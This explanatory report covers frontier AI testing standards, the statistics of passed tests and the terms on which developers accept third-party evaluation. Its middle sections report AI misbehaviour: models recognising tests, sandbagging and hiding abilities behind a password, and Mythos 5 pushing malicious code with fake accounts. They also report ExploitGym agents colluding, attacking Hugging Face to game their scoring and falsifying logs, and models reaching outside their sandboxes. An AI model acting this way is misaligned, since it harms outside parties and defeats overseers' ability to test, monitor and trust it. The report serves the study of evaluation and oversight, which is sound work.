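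A second NIST project is meant to lead to a formal standard. In its "zero drafts" programme, NIST collects comments, writes a thorough draft and gives it to a standards body as a starting point, which should help its members agree sooner. One of the first two topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST plans to send that draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. NIST published an outline in July 2025 but still had no full draft a year later. The draft will set out a general framework rather than focus on particular test methods.

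In August 2026 NIST added a third document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which presents a four-stage method for an organisation to design an assessment for its own purposes. The method suits a hospital choosing a system for its wards, but it is less useful to two governments that want to compare results, because each would design a different assessment.

INCITS, which develops information technology standards in the United States, has also begun work specifically on frontier AI. In June, the American National Standards Institute's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join the project, INCITS 594. The project will cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats, with testing as one part.

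The agenda for a July conference, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), calls this framework "newly approved". Only six weeks had passed since the call for participants, so INCITS had probably approved the project, not a finished text, and testers have nothing to follow yet. According to the agenda, the framework will draw on risk management processes that leading developers have published, so those companies' existing practices will shape it.

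### What developers do

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, described many of those habits in a technical report in April 2025. The Forum calls the report a snapshot of current practice. It is not binding, but it does more than the other documents to connect tests to actual harm. Developers begin with threat modelling, in which they and outside experts work out how someone might use a model to cause a disaster. They then choose among three kinds of assessment.

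The method that takes the least work is a relative assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can treat the new model as safe too. This doesn't work for a model that outperforms all its predecessors, which is the case a frontier standard most needs to cover.

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply a skill that would-be attackers lack. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they can't do the laboratory work, testers measure whether the model can guide novices through it. The result is only as reliable as the experts' belief about what stops attackers.

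Threat simulation tests the main steps of an attack instead of relying on a single bottleneck. Novices attempt a harmless version of those steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. This comparison comes much closer to measuring real harm than a benchmark score does. But if 12 of 40 novices succeed with Larch's help and 6 of 40 without it, somebody still has to decide whether doubling the success rate is acceptable.

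The report leaves that decision to each developer's safety policy. It also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it, and making clear who is responsible for acting on the results. The NAAIMES guidance has no equivalent, since it is for outside testers.

In later comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models. Testers know what an X-ray classifier for pneumonia should do and how it can fail, but nobody can list in advance everything a frontier model might do. The forum also wants testers to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. It is reasonable not to blame a model for information found in any textbook, but if marginal risk were the only test, each developer could justify a slightly more dangerous model by pointing to the last one released.

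### Where the documents agree and what they leave open

The table omits INCITS 594, which has no public text, and NIST's two general frameworks, which leave most choices to the organisation using them.

| | NAAIMES guidance | ISO/IEC 42119-8, as proposed | NIST AI 800-2, draft | Frontier Model Forum report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defining the question** | State the purpose and the exact ability to measure | Identify the main concerns to cover | Define objectives first | Model the threats with experts |
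| **Choosing tasks** | Check relevance, difficulty and leaks into training data | Combine benchmarks with red-teaming by prompts | Choose benchmarks that fit the objectives | Compare models, test a bottleneck or simulate a threat |
| **Elicitation** | Tune on separate questions and record every change | Not specified | Optimise performance where the objective calls for it | Bring out full ability and separate refusals from inability |
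| **Repetition and uncertainty** | Several attempts; report uncertainty | No minimum numbers | Balance attempts against cost; analyse uncertainty | Account for uncertainty and vary the wording |
| **Reporting** | Keep full logs, versions and settings | Guidance on documentation promised | Share methods and data; qualify claims | Link the evidence to the developer's decision |
| **Security of results** | Keep test questions private where needed | Not specified | Release of transcripts an emerging practice | Safeguards for threat simulations |
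| **Pass mark** | None | None | None | Each developer's own |

The documents agree most on defining the question before running the test and on recording enough for others to check the result. They agree much less on security. Complete logs let outsiders verify a result, but the log of a successful attack may also show criminals how to repeat it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive details. According to AISI's summary, these include weapons-related test data and methods for getting round safeguards.

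Biological testing needs even more caution. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has convened a group to write voluntary methods and reporting conventions for biological tests (NTI, 2026). Members join by invitation, their names are kept secret, and they keep their discussions too general to be of practical use to an attacker. The public will find it hard to judge how well the group represents the field.

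The standards set no pass mark for two reasons. First, testers don't know how to convert a score into a probability of harm. If Larch answers 80% of virology questions correctly, nobody can calculate from that how many more people could make a pathogen. Second, how much extra risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is a political choice, and standards committees have no mandate to make it. Company policies do contain thresholds, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that they often don't spell out the reasons for those thresholds or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm.

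### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Developers can ignore these documents unless a law or contract requires them to follow one. For example, a hospital group's contract to buy Larch could require tests under ISO/IEC 42119-8. If the developer skipped them, the hospital group could sue for breach of contract. Governments could set the same condition when they buy models, without passing a law.

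Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard", and a developer that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. As with the code of practice, a developer can instead show compliance by other means. ISO/IEC texts can become European standards, as SC 42's AI vocabulary already has. Until there is a harmonised standard, developers can rely on the code, which, as NAAIMES notes, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

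California's SB 53 refers to standards more loosely. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Once INCITS 594 is finished, a developer would have to explain how it uses that standard, but it could say that it uses very little of it.

Lawmakers need to check what a standard requires before they adopt it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks, and considers the difference easy to overlook. A law that required "evaluation under the NAAIMES guidance" would cover capability measurement but almost no risk identification. If a law adopted ISO/IEC 42119-8 without adding any numbers, the developer who tried fifty prompts on Larch could argue that it had met its legal duty.

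### Wait for the science, or start now?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the case for waiting to write standards. It finds that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus, and that most existing standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier models. A standard written too early could make a weak method official. Companies would build their procedures around it, regulators would accept certificates based on it, and both would resist changing it. Tests also become outdated. A standard that named AISI's expert cyber tasks in early 2025, when no model could complete them, would have been nearly useless a year later, before a committee could revise it.

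Supporters of an early standard answer that developers are releasing models anyway, and that laws in Europe and California already require developers to assess risks. While committees wait, each company chooses its own method and results stay hard to compare. The people NIST consulted wanted standards quickly, to prevent rules from fragmenting, but they also wanted rigour and a wider range of experts. These aims conflict because every additional group takes time to persuade.

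The disagreement narrows when each part of a standard is considered separately. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists lack consensus from those where people agree on what to do but organisations fail to do it. There is little reason to delay standards for the second kind. New discoveries about frontier models are unlikely to overturn the advice to keep questions used for tuning separate from those used for scoring, or to record which version was tested. Methods for testing agents, and for detecting when a model distinguishes a test from real use, are much less mature, so any rules on them should be easy to replace.

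This points to two documents on different schedules. SC 42 could set the stable parts, such as definitions, records and the format of reports. The network of institutes could publish the tasks, token budgets and number of attempts, and revise them every few months. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of standard-setters by how quickly they respond and how legitimate they are, and concludes that small groups and globally inclusive ones can work alongside each other. AISI's October 2026 proposals on how developers build models could also feed into the institutes' document.

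A law that automatically adopted each new version of the standard would let ten institutes change developers' duties without a vote in any parliament, but a law that named one version would soon require outdated tests. Lawmakers could instead let a national regulator approve each revision, and have the old version expire after a year so that the regulator could not keep it in force by doing nothing.

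## How much does a passed test show?

Suppose a government decides that a model can go on sale only if it completes 100 simulated office jobs without doing anything seriously harmful, such as deleting a client's records to hide a mistake. A hypothetical model, Larch, passes. It could still commit tens of thousands of harmful acts by the time a million people have used it, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than most people would think.

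### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let p be the chance that Larch does something harmful in any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

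If a model completes 100 trials without misbehaving, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of misbehavior is about 3%. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials would pass this test 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a model with that rate would still commit about 1,000 harmful acts in a million uses.

| Trials without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts in a million uses at that rate |
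|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

(For ten trials the shortcut is too rough, so the table gives the exact figure.) The bound is the worst rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be zero. But a regulator who wants to rule out rare disasters needs far more trials than testers usually run. Testers can afford thousands of short conversations, but not thousands of long tasks. At 100 million tokens each, 3,000 attempts at AISI's network attack could use 300 billion tokens.

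The calculation also assumes that testers notice every harmful act. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of individual test runs, and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

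### Why real trials are not independent

Testers would more likely write 30 jobs for Larch and run each one 100 times than write 3,000 different jobs. If Larch's behaviour depends entirely on the job, the repeats add no information, so the testers have only 30 trials and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The truth usually lies somewhere in between. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per job and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different jobs) to 1 (identical). With 100 runs per job and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 runs give as much information as about 59 independent ones, and the bound is 5%. AISI allows for this clustering when it reports capability scores, by randomly resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times to see how much the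 scores vary. That method can't show the uncertainty in a clean record, because resampling results that contain no harmful acts always gives none.

The jobs are also not a random sample of what people will ask Larch to do. Users will use it with tools, in situations and in languages that the testers never tried. Some will deliberately look for the exceptions, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 is little protection against someone willing to rewrite a request 1,000 times.

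Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a possible meltdown into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson and colleagues point out that this method works only if engineers can identify in advance most of the ways the system can fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. So even a very low bound applies only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to test for.

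Failures after release are not independent either. Every copy of Larch has the same weights, so whatever triggers a failure in one copy could trigger it in all of them. The 1,000 harmful acts might all happen on the afternoon when a popular website changes its layout, rather than being spread over a year.

### Why a low score may understate a model

Many pre-release tests measure whether Larch could do harm if someone wanted it to, rather than how often it does. The usual error in these tests is to stop testing too early. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the test set-up is only a claim about that set-up. The difference between what a test brings out and what the model can do is called the elicitation gap.

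AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a test result can depend on the number of tokens a model is allowed to use. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best models, this "time horizon" was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a standard required extra safeguards at eight hours, the same models would pass at the lower limit and fail at the higher one. The 14-hour figure should be treated with some caution because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in the spring, but the time horizon clearly increased with the token limit.

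A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A standard with a fixed budget would therefore become more lenient with each generation of models.

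The remedy is to test at many token budgets and report the scores as a curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, running each task five times. They used only simple aids, giving models far more tokens than usual and letting them summarise earlier work when their context filled up and submit new answers repeatedly. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the curve has gone flat, the testers may have found the model's limit, though a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten a curve. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget, so larger budgets aren't always needed.

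In one version of the experiment, models were told after each submission whether it was right. How realistic this is depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in worked, so this version is the fair one for cyber tests, but someone trying to make a pathogen might wait weeks to find out whether an attempt worked.

Money doesn't close the gap entirely. Outside testers may have a model for two weeks, while criminals can work on it for as long as it is on sale. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on prompts, tools and the software around it, and much of that software may not exist at the time of the test.

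People can also train a model further. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. In another case, a coding ability that developers had tried to disrupt came back only after this kind of fine-tuning. No prompt the researchers tried brought it out, so a tester who could only send prompts would have reported that the ability was gone.

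A standard can partly allow for all this with a safety margin. If testers expect a year of better tools to double Larch's time horizon, the safeguards for an eight-hour horizon should start when its measured horizon reaches four hours. Testers would have to guess the size of the margin, but leaving it out means assuming that tools will not improve.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything above assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, gives reason to doubt that. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

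The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be under test, not how often it was deceptive. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it may act as it would have anyway. The figure also comes from one test. A cautious model might consider the same possibility while answering a real customer, so without a matching figure for ordinary use, nobody can tell how much of the 96% is a reaction to testing.

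If a model usually suspects that it is being tested, the test gives very little evidence about how it acts when it doesn't. Suppose Larch goes through 3,000 independent trials without harm, but writes in 96% of them that it may be under test. The remaining 120 trials give an upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of harm when it doesn't suspect a test, not the 0.1% that all 3,000 would give. Even 2.5% is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

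Researchers can sometimes find such unwritten recognition by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. This measure is more worrying than the 96% because it concerns choices and not just thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, so readers can't correct the test results for it.

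An experiment on an earlier model gives some evidence of the effect's size. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the company's system card, the model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less overall than Claude Opus 4.6 did with nothing suppressed. The tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, but had not hidden a different character. This may not be true of newer models. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so at least some models behave differently when observed.

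Testers try to make their scenarios harder to recognise. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in the open-source tool it was based on. This addresses only part of the problem, because a model that doesn't bring up the possibility of a test may still be able to recognise one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines separately whether models raise the possibility themselves and whether they can tell a test from real use when asked. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither tried to sabotage safety research of its own accord. But AISI also found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when prompted, and it declined to conclude that the models would never sabotage anything.

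A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If Larch scored low on hacking tasks because a high score would delay its release, more tokens and better prompts might not raise its score, but changing the model sometimes does. Fine-tuning can bring back a hidden ability, as it did in the password experiment. Adding random noise to the model can too, but it reveals little if the model was already doing its best. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among the limits of the company's safety case, that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

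Believing it is being tested can make a model behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

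Bad behaviour in a test matters even if the model thought nothing was real, because a model that reaches that conclusion too easily may reach it about a real company's network. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated.

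### When a test harms outsiders

OpenAI had a larger incident than AISI's that same month. It was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software weaknesses, when agents it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and got into its servers.

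The agents seem to have been looking more for information about how the benchmark was scored than for the answers. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to make the scoring program mark them as passed anyway. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also experimented with falsifying the record of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

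Any score from these runs would have been close to meaningless, because the agents were sharing their work, so the trials were not independent, and some of the logs were false. More seriously, the test itself harmed a company that had no part in the experiment. At least one of the models involved was internal.

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, which had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. In an earlier case at AISI, a model given a task that was unsolvable because of a misconfiguration ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off an alarm and caused no damage.

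A testing standard therefore has to cover the test site as well as the questions and the scoring. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the right aim, an environment that prevents harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Testers would have to check from inside the environment that it is cut off, keep separate runs from reaching one another, and store the logs where no agent can edit them. They would also need someone watching who can stop the run, and a procedure for warning outsiders. One simple rule would be to confirm that every task has a solution, since impossible tasks played a part at both OpenAI and AISI. NAAIMES's planned guidance on agents is the obvious place for such rules.

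Tight containment makes a test less realistic. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access because real attackers have it. Testing in a sealed environment may understate what a model can do and may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested. Tight containment is still justified for the most dangerous capabilities, but the report of the result should mention these drawbacks.

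### What testers can conclude from their access

METR's investigation also shows how access affects findings. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the scope excluded the quality of its safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but could not estimate how likely something similar was to happen again.

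*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for describing such differences. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short test of one system to continuous verification of a whole company.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
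| **AAL-2, moderate** | At least months; some view of the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
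| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when they published the paper in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, and they stress that their cost figures are very uncertain.

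With two weeks' access, the institute testing Larch would fall short of even a typical AAL-1 audit. It could honestly conclude something like "we found no evidence of serious hacking ability in two weeks of prompting". This is true and useful, but it could easily become "independent experts found Larch safe" in a press release. Auditors at AAL-2 could say more, because they can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging and confirm that the version on sale is the one they tested.

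Under an international standard, governments will need different levels of the scale depending on how far they trust one another. Two allies might accept each other's AAL-2 results. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. Even AAL-2 is expensive for public bodies. Ten such audits would cost at least $10 million, the entire annual budget of the US testing centre.

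They would also let every finding expire. A conclusion about Larch would list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse if the developer changed the model so much that those conditions were no longer met.

### False comfort and useful warnings

Some critics think these weaknesses make passing a test worse than useless. In *Claude Mythos*, the AI commentator thezvi argues that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's evaluations, if training happened to produce those strategies unnoticed. Thezvi cites as evidence a test with a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Thezvi also doubts that passing every test honestly would be enough once models become much more capable. Thezvi accepted Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview itself, so the argument is about future models.

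The danger is greater when the pass is official. A hospital that would have watched Larch closely may monitor it less once a government institute has approved it, and a developer could cite the approval in court after an accident. If the approval rests on 100 trials at a small token budget, people will have become less careful on the basis of very little information.

The reply is that tests give stronger evidence of a problem than of its absence. A clean result has many possible explanations. But if Larch completes the network attack four times in ten, and testers confirm that it didn't cheat and was scored correctly, then it has that ability, whatever doubts remain about elicitation or awareness. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were positive findings of this kind, as were the nine bad runs out of 43 in its later test of Mythos 5. Fairly small tests can catch problems that common. If the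 true rate was 9 in 43, ten independent runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing at least one bad result.

How much a pass should reassure us depends on what share of flawed models the test catches. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden flaw, and sound models always pass. If the test catches 80% of the flawed models, a pass lowers the chance that Larch is flawed from 10% to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, a pass lowers the chance to about 8%. The sceptics are in effect claiming that alignment tests catch few flawed models, at least when the models are capable enough to hide their flaws. Nobody knows the true catch rate, but testers can estimate it by planting flaws in some models and checking how often colleagues find them without being told which models were altered. A standard could require testers to publish their success rate in such exercises. That rate would still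 overstate how well the test works if naturally arising flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

The sceptics' case is stronger for alignment tests than for capability tests. A well-funded capability test with fine-tuning and a flat performance curve is decent evidence of what a model can't yet do, as long as tools stay roughly the same. A clean result on an alignment test is weak evidence by itself if the model suspects nearly every time that it is being tested. Besides alignment tests, Anthropic's Risk Report draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, and monitoring of internal use.

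This suggests that the law should treat passed and failed tests differently. If a model fails, the developer should have to respond, such as by delaying the release or adding safeguards. A pass should allow the process to continue but should not shield the developer from liability or end anyone's duty to monitor the model.

Monitoring the model in a limited release can also provide the large number of trials that testing can't. If selected customers used Larch for 300,000 independent, real tasks and monitors found no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm for that kind of use would be 1 in 100,000. But this bound depends on the monitors' ability to detect harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour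 are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

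## Which developers support a common standard, and on what terms?

Most leading American developers now back some kind of common testing, but they have agreed to very different terms. A developer can let outsiders test its models, publish the results, or let someone else block a release. Testing and publication take staff time and sometimes embarrass the company. A blocked release can cost it months of revenue from a model it has already paid to train, so its position on blocking is the best indication of how much control it would give up.

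### Anthropic: certification before release

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, because it thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good detailed rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that this had changed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a training-computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. If the assessment showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

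Anthropic's company page *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, but only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to publish summaries of their tests and regular risk reports. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

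In Amodei's essay, a third party tests the model, while in the company's summary, at least one independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's own evaluations and risk reports. A reviewer could notice that the developer of Larch, the invented model, had stopped its hacking test at one million tokens, but only a tester with access to Larch could find out what happens at 100 million. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the full framework is meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient reviewer, and calls for evaluators to have no financial ties to the company.

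Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism. Within days of his essay, a Commerce Department order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to suspend both models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* and Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) both discuss this coincidence. Anthropic disputed the order, which was consistent with its proposal, since the proposal would have required a third-party assessment first. The dispute also suggests that even a company that asks for a government veto will contest a particular use of it, so any law would need a quick appeal procedure.

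In September, Amodei added a second proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on every frontier developer to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He cites the precedent of government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators, without waiting for competitors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent.

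Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November, and now wants legislation to include them. The evaluators could examine models while they are in internal use, which tests timed to a launch miss. However, the September plan gives them no power to stop a release.

Anthropic's conduct is mixed. In the same month as the September essay, it declined to let AISI, the British government's institute, test Mythos 5.1 before release. It invited one evaluator and turned away another, so it still decides who sees its models. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for slower progress. The faster pace leaves evaluators less time for each model, but it doesn't breach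 any promise about testing, and Amodei has argued that some of the coordination he wants needs government support.

### Google DeepMind: a body that industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

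The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". If Larch qualified, its developer would share it with testers for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The testers would examine its abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

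Hassabis accepts that somebody else could stop a release, but only once the procedure had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He doesn't say who would decide that the procedure was ready, or what score would count as a pass. Without a deadline, the voluntary stage could last for years. He also asks for less publication than Anthropic does. Frontier developers would be "encouraged" to publish technical details of their models, and he does not propose that the body publish its own findings.

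Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hopes his plan would lead to shared international standards. The plan would apply to models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. A Chinese developer that wanted to sell in the United States would therefore have to submit its model to a body that works with American security agencies and national laboratories. Few Chinese developers would agree to that unless the Chinese government's testers got similar access to American models.

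Google has been slower to sign agreements than Hassabis's plan might suggest. Google DeepMind signed with CAISI, the US testing centre, almost two years after OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google did not join the Paris declaration.

### OpenAI: shared methods without a veto

OpenAI has put most of its effort into making test results comparable. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. This could fill part of the gap in ISO's drafts, since a standard of "adequate" elicitation is of little use until someone specifies what assessors should look for. Because the criteria will be modular, a company that builds a product on an existing model could reuse the evidence about that model and test only what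 it had added.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested and with what tools and resources, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. It calls for a stronger CAISI and for a network of national institutes that recognise one another's evidence.

OpenAI's account of Appia does not mention blocking a release. The company's June 2026 plan for federal regulation does address the question, but differently from Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the plan, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment. If Larch failed, the evaluator would tell the government and the developer, and the developer could still deploy it unless another law prevented it.

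OpenAI's conduct broadly fits this position. Both CAISI and AISI have tested its models, and OpenAI says their work led to improvements. It also let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack from inside its offices, but it set the period that METR could examine. In June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it has not proposed a general rule for such interference.

### The Standards Authority and the FINRA model

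OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. As of the latest detailed reports, in late September, the working group was still considering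 candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

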